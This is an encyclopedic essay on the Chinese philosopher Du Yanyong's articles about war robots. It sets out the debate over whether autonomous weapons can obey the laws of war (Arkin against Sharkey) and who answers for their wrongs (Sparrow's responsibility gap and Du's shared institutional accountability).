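# Du Yanyong on the ethics of military robots and autonomous weapons

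## Du Yanyong's work on war robots and the debate it entered

Du Yanyong (杜严勇) is a Chinese philosopher of technology who works on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. In 2014 Du published 现代战争机器人的伦理困境 ("The ethical dilemmas of modern war robots") in the journal *Studies in Ethics* (伦理学研究). In 机器人伦理中的道德责任问题研究 ("A study of moral responsibility in robot ethics"), Du (2017) considers which people and organisations should answer for what robots do. The two articles bear on three questions that philosophers, lawyers and diplomats still dispute: whether a robot can fight within the laws of war, who is responsible when it does wrong, and whether states should restrict or ban robots that kill.

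The Journal of Dialectics of Nature, which has published several of Du's papers, lists Du at the School of Marxism of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Chinese philosophers of science often work in schools of Marxism because their subject developed in China as a branch of Marxist theory. The address line of Du's 2022 paper *An Analysis of Fundamental Issues in the Research of Artificial Intelligence Ethical Risk Prevention* places Du at the School of Humanities of Tongji University, also in Shanghai, by June of that year. The journal's entry is undated and probably predates the move.

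Du uses the term "war robot" (战争机器人) broadly, including both drones flown by a pilot in a distant control room and machines that find and shoot their own targets. Most of the international debate concerns only the second kind, which diplomats call "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or autonomous weapons for short.

### Autonomy and the laws of war

Writers on autonomous weapons usually sort degrees of autonomy by the human's role. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire until that person picks the target and gives the order, as with most armed drones. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon can pick and attack targets by itself while someone watches and can call it off. If nobody is watching, or nobody could step in, the human is "out of the loop". The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. For example, a supervisor who has two seconds to veto a machine's choice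 is nominally on the loop, but it would be odd to say that the supervisor controls the weapon.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons without referring to the loop. Its *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016) ("Views of the ICRC on autonomous weapon systems"), a paper for a diplomatic meeting in Geneva, calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention, however simple its software. The ICRC calls selecting and attacking targets "critical functions", and selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking them. The definition therefore covers some weapons already in service, such as ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The ICRC sees this as an advantage because people can judge whether existing weapons are legally and ethically acceptable,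 then use those judgements to work out which new developments would cause trouble. Others prefer a narrower definition that covers only the most worrying systems.

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. It binds all sides, whoever started the war. Two of its rules come up in almost everything people write about war robots.

Discrimination, which lawyers also call distinction, is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only the combatants. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected, so recognising a uniform is not enough to comply with the law. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition store next to an occupied apartment block. The store is a lawful target, but the commander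 must still judge whether destroying it is worth the deaths that will probably follow, and there is no formula for weighing military advantage against those deaths.

The diplomats who wrote these rules had human commanders in mind. When Du took up the subject, engineers and philosophers already disagreed openly about whether software could follow the rules.

### The debate in 2013 and 2014

Du was working on the article by September 2013, since its web references give access dates of 10 and 20 September. This was ten months after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in their report *Losing Humanity*, and a few months after a group of non-governmental organisations launched an international campaign for a ban.

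Governments had not yet begun to negotiate. Zhu, Qiao and Su (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中"人类控制"的联盟政治* ("The coalition politics of 'human control' in the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons"), date the diplomatic debate from 2014, when states began discussing the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2016 the states set up a formal group of governmental experts. They have continued to disagree about how to define the weapons and how much control a human must keep over the use of force.

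Du's article appeared in the fifth issue of *Studies in Ethics* for 2014, probably around September, since the second issue came out in March. The first CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons had taken place that May, but none of Du's references reflect it, and the most recent date from 2012. The article therefore belongs to the stage of the debate when academics and campaigners had set out their positions but most states had not.

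The subject was new in China. Xie, Chen and Yang (2019), in *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突?* ("How should we understand the ethical conflicts of artificial intelligence?"), reviewed 298 papers on the ethics of AI from 1997 to 2018 and judged that Chinese research lagged behind research abroad, where lethal autonomous weapons were an established topic. Some Chinese work on the morality of machines did exist. Half a year before Du's article, *Studies in Ethics*, the journal of China's national ethics society, published *The Moral Issues Caused by Artificial Intelligence* by Wang Donghao (2014), then a doctoral student at Nankai University. Wang assumed that intelligent machines must follow a principle of doing no harm, and suggested that designers might develop a machine's powers of decision and moral control within that limit. He also wanted humans and machines to work as joint systems, partly because this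 would make it easier to settle who was responsible when something went wrong.

A war robot's purpose includes killing people, so it cannot follow the principle of doing no harm, which may suit a care robot or a factory robot. Rules for how it ought to behave need a standard that permits some killing and forbids the rest, and the laws of war are the obvious candidate.

### The 2014 article and its sources

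The article begins on page 98 of its issue. Tencent Research Institute's *War Robots* (2021), a chapter in an English-language book on artificial intelligence, lists it under Du's name. A search found neither the article's text nor its abstract, so any account of it has to rely on its title, bibliographic details and 21 references, which show what questions Du took up but not how Du answered them.

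The references in Du's article are in neither alphabetical nor chronological order. Chinese journals commonly number references in the order the text first cites them, and if Du's article does this, the list roughly shows the order of its topics.

It starts with *Losing Humanity* and then turns to the machines. A January 2012 *Los Angeles Times* story describes a drone with "no pilot anywhere", with the question of who is accountable for it in the headline. Two more reports, from 2007 and 2010, cover the armed sentry robots that South Korea placed along its border with the North. A survey by Huang Yuancan (2009) covers the military robot industry in China and abroad. So Du was considering working hardware, some of which, particularly the Korean sentries, was close to the line between remote control and autonomy.

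Du's article on robots also cites three works about soldiers. Gregory Daddis wrote about how fear affects fighting units. S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian, claimed in *Men Against Fire* that only a minority of infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in combat, a claim that later historians have doubted. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, argued in *On Killing* that most people have a deep resistance to killing another person at close range. These works are relevant because a robot has no fear and no resistance to killing. This can be counted in the robot's favour, because frightened soldiers panic and shoot the wrong people, or against it, because a soldier's reluctance to kill sometimes prevents a massacre. The three works could support either argument, so the citations alone do not show which one Du made.

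The middle of the list concerns moral machines. Colin Allen and colleagues (2005) described three ways of building one. In a top-down design, programmers write an ethical theory or a set of rules into the machine, which works out what to do in each case. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from experience, without an explicit theory. A hybrid design combines the two. Du also cited two works by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, including the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), which set out how a robot's software might keep its use of force within the laws of war. This group also includes the collection *Robot Ethics* (2012). Its lead editor, Patrick Lin, had already written *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney 2008), an early study of the risks, ethics and design of military robots, which the US Navy's research office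 funded.

The critics come next in the list. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, wrote "Grounds for Discrimination" (2008) about whether autonomous robots could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. An article by the psychologist Albert Bandura is listed between these two. Bandura studied how ordinary people switch off their moral standards when they take part in cruelty, for instance by shifting responsibility to a superior or thinking of the victims as less than human. His article is not about robots. It may have been cited in a discussion of what happens to people who kill through a machine or let a machine do the killing, though this is a guess based on its place in the list.

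The final references shift from warfare to research and design. They include a paper on building ethics into robots by design, an introduction to "roboethics" by Gianmarco Veruggio and Fiorella Operto, and the third volume of the Chinese edition of Einstein's works, which collects his social and political writings. These suggest that the article ended by discussing the duties of designers and scientists, as articles of this kind often do.

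Du cited both Arkin and Sharkey, who disagreed with each other. Arkin thought that robots might one day respect the laws of war better than soldiers do, and Sharkey thought this far-fetched. The citations alone do not show which of them Du sided with.

Nineteen of the 21 references in Du's 2014 article are in English, and one of the two in Chinese is the translation of Einstein. The list includes no treaties, legal commentaries, or Chinese government or army documents. Du took up a debate that Western academics, journalists and human rights lawyers had begun, and brought it to the readers of a Chinese ethics journal. Later Chinese writing on the subject looks different, judging by *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, a survey of official, military and academic sources by Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026). They found an active debate, most of it later than Du's article, with three leading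 ideas: that ethical frameworks should rest on state sovereignty rather than universal standards, that human control means control under the leadership of the Communist Party, and that some ambiguity is useful because it leaves room for both international cooperation and national security.

The article found readers outside philosophy. The chapter by Tencent Research Institute, which wrote the book with other Tencent units and a government-affiliated research academy, cites it alongside works on unmanned and "intelligentised" warfare. The article and the chapter also both cite *Losing Humanity*, Huang's industry survey and one of the reports on the Korean sentries.

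### From war robots to AI governance

After 2014 Du's work widened from military robots to robots in general and then to artificial intelligence. In 2015 Du published a paper on the ethical problems of robot applications and obtained a national research grant, one of 26 on AI ethics that Xie and colleagues counted from 2002 to 2017. They credit Du with an approach that has internal and external parts. Internally, designers should build ethical standards into the machine, and there should be limits on contested or unsafe applications and on how intelligent the machine may become. Externally, designers need a stronger sense of social responsibility, and somebody has to assess and manage the product's safety and win public acceptance for it.

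Du continued this line in two 2016 papers. One was a preliminary discussion of machine ethics, the field that studies how to make machines take moral considerations into account, and the other dealt with the safety of AI. Hou (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("On the current state of AI ethics research in China"), sums up the safety paper's proposals as ethical design and limits on where people use AI and on its level of intelligence. Du's reason, in Hou's summary, was that AI would bring risks nobody could foresee, even if it never surpassed humanity as Stephen Hawking had warned it would.

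The 2016 paper supports only the conclusion that Du regarded limits on the use of AI as a legitimate tool. Killing in war is a natural place to start with such limits, but Hou names no field in the summary.

The article on responsibility followed in 2017. In 2021 Du and Wu Hong wrote on the governance of AI ethics, under a title about moving from principles to action. The abstract of the 2022 paper on ethical risk prevention reads like a programme for the whole field. Du describes the research as still at an early stage, with three goals: to clarify the ethical risks, to find flexible and effective measures against them, and to give the development of AI ethical support. The urgent tasks are to broaden the theory, evaluate the risks, put ethical design into practice and solve the "core" risks first. Du writes about prevention as something that should help AI develop, an outlook quite different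 from that of campaigners who want to stop a technology before armies adopt it. This does not mean that Du would oppose a ban on one particular use.

In another 2022 paper, Du again combined design with limits, proposing that developers build sex robots as artificial moral agents (machines that take moral considerations into account when they act) and that there be a bottom line for the robots' development and use. Du has since co-written papers on "ethics washing" (2025), the practice of professing ethical principles for show, and on paternalism in medical AI (2026). None of these later papers is about weapons.

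## Whether robots can fight within the laws of war

Du's 2014 article cites both Arkin, who thinks software could make a robot follow the rules of discrimination and proportionality, and Sharkey, who thinks it could not. In *Killing Made Easy*, a chapter in *Robot Ethics* (2012), Sharkey argues that soldiers must overcome fear of being killed and resistance to killing, and that weapons used from a distance get around both. Sharkey relies on Daddis for the point about fear and on Marshall and Grossman for the point about resistance. Du cites the same three works just before *Robot Ethics*, so Du probably took this material from Sharkey's chapter. This does not show that Du also accepted Sharkey's conclusions about robots.

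### Arkin's case for robots

Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, who sometimes commit crimes. He has cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. If robots broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do, civilians would be better off even if the robots still made mistakes. Lin and colleagues adopted the same test in their report for the US Navy. They considered it a low standard but a very important one to meet.

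Arkin's best argument is that a robot does not need to protect itself. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint. A soldier has a second or two to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a frightened parent on the way to hospital, and waiting may be fatal if it is a bomber. A robot can wait, because if the driver is a bomber, the army loses a machine. Commanders can therefore order it not to shoot first, which would be hard to ask of a person. The robot does not have to be clever to have this advantage, but there must be nobody behind it, since a machine that guards a barracks has people to protect and cannot wait so long.

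Arkin also points out that robots feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Lin and colleagues add that robots do not get tired or demoralised, and that a robot could report the crimes of the soldiers around it, though they worry about the effect on trust within a unit. Sharkey quotes an opposing view from Major Daniel Davis, an American officer who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. Davis wrote that a machine has no compassion, cannot show mercy and cannot sense that something is wrong and act without orders. I think both observations are right but concern different cases, since revenge leads soldiers to break the law, while mercy often leads them to spare people they could lawfully have killed.

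### The ethical governor

Arkin's third argument is that engineers can build the rules of war into the machine. The 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* describes a component called the ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the weapon that carries them out. In outline, it works like this:

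1. The robot's control software proposes an attack on a particular target.
2. The governor gathers the evidence, including what the sensors report, how certain the identification is, where the target is and what the commander has specified about the mission.
3. It checks the attack against a list of prohibitions, which programmers have taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement and written in formal logic. A single violation blocks the attack.
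4. It checks whether any instruction requires the attack, such as an order to engage that kind of target in that area. If none does, the weapon stays off.
5. It estimates the harm to civilians and protected buildings for each available weapon, aiming pattern and firing position. It then looks for an option that keeps the harm within the limit for a target of that importance, and blocks the attack if there is none.

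The robot may fire only if the proposal passes every step. It does nothing by default, so a robot with no instructions would never shoot.

Arkin's group tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks it from firing because the cemetery is a protected site. This shows that the logic works once the machine has the right facts. But the simulation supplied those facts, including who the people were, and getting them is the hard part on a battlefield. Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, concludes that nobody can build an ethical controller in software.

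### Sharkey's objections

Sharkey first objects that cameras, infrared and lasers might let a robot detect that something is a human, or at least an animal, but not much else. Laboratory systems could recognise faces and expressions, but they did poorly with people who were moving. This part has dated, since cameras now routinely pick out faces in moving crowds. But Sharkey also argues that telling fighters from civilians often means working out what people intend, and the chapter's examples of this are harder to dismiss. In one, somebody has forced children to carry empty rifles, and a robot that recognised every rifle perfectly would still mistake them for fighters. In another, insurgents are burying their dead.

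The second objection is that "civilian" has no definition a program can apply. A programmer can easily write "if civilian, do not shoot", but must then tell the computer what a civilian is. The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the definition to common sense, according to Sharkey, and the 1977 protocol to the conventions essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant.

In 2012 this was a strong argument against robots that run on hand-written rules. It is weaker against machines that learn from examples, which can recognise a cat without being given a definition of one. These machines need many correctly labelled examples, but civilians and combatants can be hard to label. Two men in the same clothes may stand on the same corner with the same phone, one reporting troop movements and the other calling home, and a photograph does not show which is which. Under the protocol, a person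 counts as a civilian in case of doubt. A machine can follow that rule, but if it did so strictly in a guerrilla war, it might hardly ever fire.

Thirdly, proportionality needs judgement. Sharkey has elsewhere distinguished an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and angle that will do the least incidental harm, which a computer may well do better than a person. The hard problem is deciding whether the remaining harm is worth the military gain. The governor's fifth step solves the easy problem, but for the hard one it uses a limit that somebody entered beforehand, without knowing what the situation would be when the robot fired.

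Sharkey concedes that if all enemy fighters wore clearly marked uniforms, the difficulties might not differ much from those of ordinary bombardment. He also reports that every armed drone then in service had a human in the loop, and that this did little to protect villagers in Waziristan, Pakistan. According to the Pakistani press, strikes there that killed fourteen al-Qaeda leaders may also have killed more than 600 civilians. Sharkey means this as a criticism of drones, but it also helps Arkin's argument, because it shows how low the human standard can be.

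Others dispute Sharkey's reading of the law. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) replies to critics who say that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected people. Wood argues that these critics misunderstand the principle of distinction, define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore how armed forces are developing and using them. That principle places a duty on people. An artillery shell cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but it is lawful to fire one at a tank in an empty field. By the same reasoning, a commander could lawfully send a robot that cannot distinguish between targets to a place where it could hit only enemy tanks.

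I find this convincing for a minefield-like robot in a desert or at sea, but much less so for one that moves through a town for hours. The commander cannot know in advance whom it will meet, so the machine itself has to distinguish combatants from civilians. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) takes a similar view of the scope of Arkin's case. Sparrow reviews two rounds of debate between Arkin and the critics and finds the case for autonomous targeting stronger than critics usually admit, at least in restricted settings, but still defends the intuition that something is wrong with it.

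### A surrender at the Korean border

The SGR-A1, one of the sentry guns in the news reports that Du cites, works in about as restricted a setting as there is. Samsung developed it for the border with North Korea. It has day and night cameras, a microphone and loudspeaker for challenging intruders, and a machine gun. Accounts differ on whether it could fire without a human order, though a company spokesman told reporters in 2010 that it could not. Suppose it can, and a man in a North Korean uniform walks out of the trees at three in the morning with one arm raised.

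The uniform settles little, because he may be surrendering. North Korean soldiers have crossed this border on foot to defect. Press reports suggested that the gun could recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, but this man has raised only one, perhaps because the other is injured or holding a grenade. He keeps walking after being ordered to stop over the loudspeaker, but he may not have heard the order.

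Arkin's governor prohibits shooting people who have surrendered, but the prohibition applies only if the software has classified the person as surrendering. Arkin can answer that the gun should hold fire and call a guard, since it has no life to lose. That is probably the right thing to do, and many human sentries would be too scared to do it. But the enemy will learn about it. If one raised arm is enough to stop the gun, attackers will raise an arm, and the soldiers asleep behind it will suffer for the mistake. The army has to choose how certain the machine must be before it fires, and with any setting it will sometimes shoot someone who is surrendering or spare an attacker.

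Proportionality hardly matters while the man is alone, because there are no civilians nearby to harm. If he is a soldier on a raid and a child is beside him, the gun's decision to fire must balance the child's life against stopping one attacker. The sensors can measure the distance between them and estimate the chance of hitting the child, but no measurement can determine what chance would be acceptable.

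*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple quantity that is easy to measure. A sentry gun's reliability depends on where it is used. With the same software, it might make very few mistakes in a fenced strip where almost everyone it detects is an intruder, but many in a market town.

### What soldiers do

Whether a robot would be better than a soldier depends on how soldiers behave, and some of the best-known evidence on that is questionable. Marshall interviewed American infantrymen after battles in Europe and the Pacific and claimed that only about 15 to 20 percent of riflemen were able or willing to fire. Sharkey acknowledges sharp criticism of Marshall's methods and says the exact percentages may be wrong. The historian Roger Spiller, who examined Marshall's surviving notes in the 1980s, found no sign of the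 statistics needed to support such a figure.

Sharkey thinks other evidence supports the general finding. At Wissembourg in 1870, French troops fired 48,000 rounds at Germans crossing open fields and hit 404 of them, fewer than one for every hundred shots. Grossman cites the 27,574 muskets recovered after the Battle of Gettysburg. Nine in ten were still loaded, many with more than one charge and one with 23. Grossman reads this as an unwillingness to kill. It might also be panic, since a terrified man could easily fail to notice in the noise that his musket had not gone off. Many soldiers do seem to fail to shoot the enemy, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to conscience.

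If Grossman is right, a robot lacks a restraint that most people have, which counts against it when the order is to fire on a crowd. The restraint matters less for civilians in an ordinary firefight, because a soldier's reluctance to shoot anyone doesn't help him tell who is a civilian. Fear, however, makes some soldiers run away and others shoot at anything that moves, and civilians would benefit from removing the second effect. The evidence therefore supports Arkin on crimes of panic and his critics on crimes committed under orders. A robot that obeys its programming will carry out a massacre if its commanders program it to, and the governor cannot prevent this if those commanders write the prohibitions themselves.

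Bandura's work on moral disengagement concerns the people who give the orders. People who take part in cruelty pass responsibility upwards, dehumanise their victims and use mild words for what they do. They also find it easier to hurt people whose suffering they cannot see. Sharkey's chapter describes drone crews in Nevada who fight a war thousands of miles away and go home for dinner. Some of them reportedly suffer a new kind of battle stress, which suggests that distance had not completely suppressed their consciences, but an autonomous weapon may have no crew watching at all.

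### Building a moral machine

The governor is one design for an artificial moral agent, and it is mostly top-down, in the terms Du takes from Colin Allen and colleagues. A lawyer can read the rules before the robot is deployed, but rules can conflict, fail to fit the case, or contain words like "excessive". The best-known set of top-down rules, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, would not work for a robot that fights, because the first law forbids a robot to injure a human being. Three authors still cited the laws in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, when they called for ethical and legal research on humanoid military robots, according to the South China Morning Post. They warned that large-scale use could lead to indiscriminate killing.

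A bottom-up machine can handle cases that no rule-writer thought of. But it learns partly by making mistakes, as a child learns not to hit by hitting someone and being told off, and an army cannot let a robot harm civilians in order to learn not to. Engineers can train it in simulation instead, but they may struggle to tell what it has learned or whether that learning will apply in a place unlike the simulation.

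Any modern version of the governor would probably be a hybrid, because its prohibitions refer to things like "a person who has surrendered" and the software that recognises such a person would have learned to do so from data. This weakens the main attraction of the top-down approach, since the lawyer can still read the rule but cannot tell from it when the robot will apply it. Lin and colleagues hoped to make the task smaller by asking only that a robot obey the laws of war, or behave ethically in the particular situations where an army uses it. They admitted that even this might be harder than it looks.

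### Targeting systems since then

In 2016 the political scientist Horowitz wrote in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that lethal autonomous weapons did not generally exist. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) dates their first known use against people to March 2020, when Libyan government forces sent Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones after suspected members of a rebel militia. A UN report found that the drones' programming let them attack without a data connection to an operator. It did not establish that they killed anyone in that mode, and it is not evidence that they could tell a fighter from a bystander.

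Finding and hitting a target is now relatively easy. A Semafor writer says in *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* that a robot vacuum cleaner contains almost enough technology to make a poor autonomous weapon. The Chinese authors He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical thinking on the application of AI in military*, also separate recognition from judgement. They list identification technology and moral judgement among the main ethical problems of military AI, and recommend continued work on its technical flaws.

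Large language models have changed the argument about judgement somewhat. They can describe a scene and discuss whether it looks like a funeral or an ambush, which is much closer to what Sharkey said machines lacked than anything available in 2012. Yang (2026), in *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* ("Jiang Tianjiao on Anthropic and the risks and governance of military AI"), interviewed Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University's development institute, after the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Jiang said, however, that current language models are not predictable, stable or safe enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that their errors on a real battlefield could have grave humanitarian consequences.

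## Who is responsible when a war robot does wrong

Even a robot that broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do would break them sometimes. If a soldier shoots a prisoner, a court can try the soldier and perhaps the officer who gave the order, but if a robot does it, there may be nobody a court could fairly convict. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, writing about machines that learn, named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. In 2007 Sparrow used it to argue against autonomous weapons. Du cited Sparrow's article in 2014, and in 2017 gave an answer for robots in general.

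### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew that the soldiers were surrendering and had its reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument runs as follows:

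1. A war is just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon cannot fairly answer for what it does, because they could neither predict nor control its choices.
3. The commander who sent it cannot fairly do so either, because the weapon chose its own target.
4. The machine cannot answer for its actions, because nobody can punish it.
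5. So nobody can, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly by appeal to respect. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Another, more practical reason is that war crimes trials cannot deter anyone if prosecutors have nobody to charge. Sparrow allows for accidents, so a weapon fails the condition only if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for its casualties. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines fail it because nobody decides who will step on them.

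The second premise has an exception for negligence, since programmers are to blame for the results of careless work. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepts that risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience may also act in ways its programmers never intended. Sparrow compares these programmers to parents whose children have left home.

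Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007, but thinks it becomes less fair the more a weapon really chooses for itself.

An army could lock up or scrap a robot that did wrong, but Sparrow thinks punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that people could pity. A grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the robot was "suffering" because nobody had oiled its gears. If engineers built a robot that could suffer in the full sense, losing it would be as bad as losing a soldier, and the army would no longer have its main reason for sending robots.

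Sparrow compares autonomous robots most closely to child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own decisions, which their commanding officer does not control, but they do not understand those decisions well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects robots to stay in this middle position for the foreseeable future. An army can still hold the officer responsible for what the robots do, but it then risks punishing the officer for actions that the officer could not control. Using the weapon is therefore unfair either to its victims, if no one is held responsible, or to the officer.

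Requiring a human to approve each attack would only partly avoid the problem. Sparrow describes research on cockpit displays in which software interprets the radar data and shows the pilot icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot who fires has relied on the machine's judgement. So the problem also affects some of the remotely controlled machines that Du counts as war robots.

The weakest part of the argument is what it means by "autonomous". Sparrow's bomber has beliefs and reasons, and decides to commit a crime. A weapon that has learned a bad rule from its training data is much closer to a faulty shell, and an officer who fires an unreliable weapon is responsible for firing it. *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Reasoning* (2020), a book chapter, argues that even the most sophisticated AI can only be an instrument of war, never an agent. If that is right, the comparison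 with children fails, and the comparison with artillery holds however sophisticated the machine becomes.

Other writers dispute the fourth premise. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that punishing a robot is not totally absurd, and proposes that engineers should make military robots responsive to human criticism and blame. In *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, Hellström argues that whether people should assign moral responsibility to a robot depends on its "autonomous power", particularly its ability to learn.

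### Du's answer

According to the Chinese abstract of Du's 2017 article, *On the Moral Responsibility in Robot Ethics*, a robot's growing autonomy and ability to learn do not mean that it can bear moral responsibility independently. Responsibility should fall on the people and organisations connected with the technology, including designers, manufacturers, users, government bodies and various other organisations. Du wants to define what each of them is responsible for and set up specific mechanisms to hold them accountable, and argues that society can effectively avoid "organized irresponsibility" only in this way.

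The abstract concerns robots in general and does not mention weapons or war. The English version is shorter and lists only the designer, manufacturer and user. The difference matters for war robots because a government orders them, approves them and sends them into battle.

The phrase "organized irresponsibility" comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who used it in the 1980s about pollution and industrial hazards. Forty factories may together poison a river while each complies with its permit, under rules written by several ministries, and nobody has to answer for the harm they all contributed to. This differs from Sparrow's gap because Beck's factories and ministries include people who could have acted otherwise, but the institutions let each of them blame the others.

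Du had met a military version of this problem in a 2012 *Los Angeles Times* story, *New drone has no pilot anywhere, so who's accountable?*, which the 2014 article cites. The story was about the X-47B, an experimental American jet. The Navy said it had no plans to arm the jet, although its weapons bay could carry 4,500 pounds. Sharkey told the newspaper that a robot cannot be held accountable, and asked who would be responsible: the commander who used it, the politician who authorised it, the military's procurement system or the manufacturer. Du's 2017 list is similar, but Du treats it as a set of duties to be shared out, whereas Sharkey offers his long list as a reason for worry.

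Du's 2014 article also cites "The Rules", a short document that a group of scholars began in 2010 to set out who is responsible for computing artifacts. *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012) reproduces its five rules. Under the first, the people who design, develop or deploy an artifact are responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects, and they share this responsibility with those who knowingly use it. The second states that this shared responsibility "is not a zero-sum game", so a person's share does not shrink just because more people join the project. The third holds people who knowingly use an artifact responsible for that use. The fourth requires everyone involved to make a reasonable effort to consider the wider system of people, laws and customs around the artifact, and the fifth forbids deceiving users about it. Du's position in 2017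 is close to the first two rules but puts more emphasis on institutions.

Some Chinese scholars give machines a larger role. Luo and Li, in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as moving from an instrument towards a "quasi-subject". A Shanghai University article, *On the Ethical Responsibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), rejects both treating intelligent machines as slaves and giving them the status of moral agents. It extends the idea of an agent to cover humans and machines together and assigns responsibility to all the parties connected with the machine, which in practice is close to Du's answer.

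It is harder for Du to explain why organisations belong on the list of responsible parties when robots do not. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks whether machines can be responsible if companies, which are not human either, can be. Sparrow's test of suffering would exclude both machines and companies. Du could reply that a company or ministry consists of people who can explain a decision, change the policy and feel the effects of a penalty, and a robot does not.

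### A careless army and a careful one

Suppose a ground robot kills eleven soldiers who have stacked their rifles beside a road and are waiting to surrender. An inquiry finds a small failure at each stage. The manufacturer of the robot's camera knew that the camera worked badly in snow and mentioned this in an appendix. The company that built the robot assumed that the defence ministry would test it in winter. The ministry skipped those tests to meet a deadline, and the commander received a card labelled "all weather".

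Du's proposal works well here. If the army had named in advance who must test for snow and who may stop the deployment, the failure might not have happened, and if it had, investigators would know whom to blame. Under the second rule, each of the four parties answers in full for what it could reasonably foresee, instead of taking a quarter of the blame. Sparrow need not object to any of this, because he already accepts that negligent people are responsible.

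Now suppose everyone took due care. The engineers tested the robot in all seasons, the manufacturer disclosed its error rate, the ministry's reviewers found that it made fewer mistakes than infantry, and the commander stayed within the limits they set. But the robot keeps learning in the field. In an earlier fight, some enemy soldiers stacked their rifles, waited, and picked them up again to shoot. The robot has since learned to treat stacked rifles as a sign of an ambush, and nobody has had a chance to notice.

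The inquiry can use Du's list to decide whom to question, but everyone on it can show that they did their duty. "The Rules" would also excuse them, because it holds people responsible for an artifact's effects only as far as they could reasonably foresee them. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, treats harms of this kind as a separate problem, which is the one Sparrow had in mind.

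One reply is that the army did not take due care, because it let a weapon change its criteria for an ambush after the tests, so the tests no longer described the weapon. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that commanders may not use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they use it, and that those who authorise it anyway are culpable. On this view, any gap in accountability results from a deliberate or negligent choice by an institution. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* makes the same point about artificial agents in general, arguing that if nobody can fairly answer for one, that is because people decided to release it on those terms. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap.

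This is a strong reply where robots keep learning in the field. An army can stop the learning before deployment, and if it chooses not to, it is responsible for that choice. But a robot with fixed software can still misread a scene that no reasonable tester would have thought of, so there would still be some killings for which nobody is to blame. By Sparrow's own standard, whether these killings make the weapon unacceptable depends on how common they are. If inquiries could trace nearly all wrongful killings by robots to somebody's fault, the rest would be accidents of the kind that Sparrow accepts. Nobody has the casualty records needed to check this.

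Suppose the army had instead made a colonel responsible for everything the robot did, and the colonel had agreed in writing. After the killing, it seems fair to expect the colonel to explain what happened, apologise to the families and perhaps give up the command, but it would not be fair to send the colonel to prison. Agreeing in advance to take the blame does not make a person guilty, and an officer who accepts a posting under orders has hardly agreed freely. Assigning duties beforehand therefore makes some consequences fair, but not criminal punishment.

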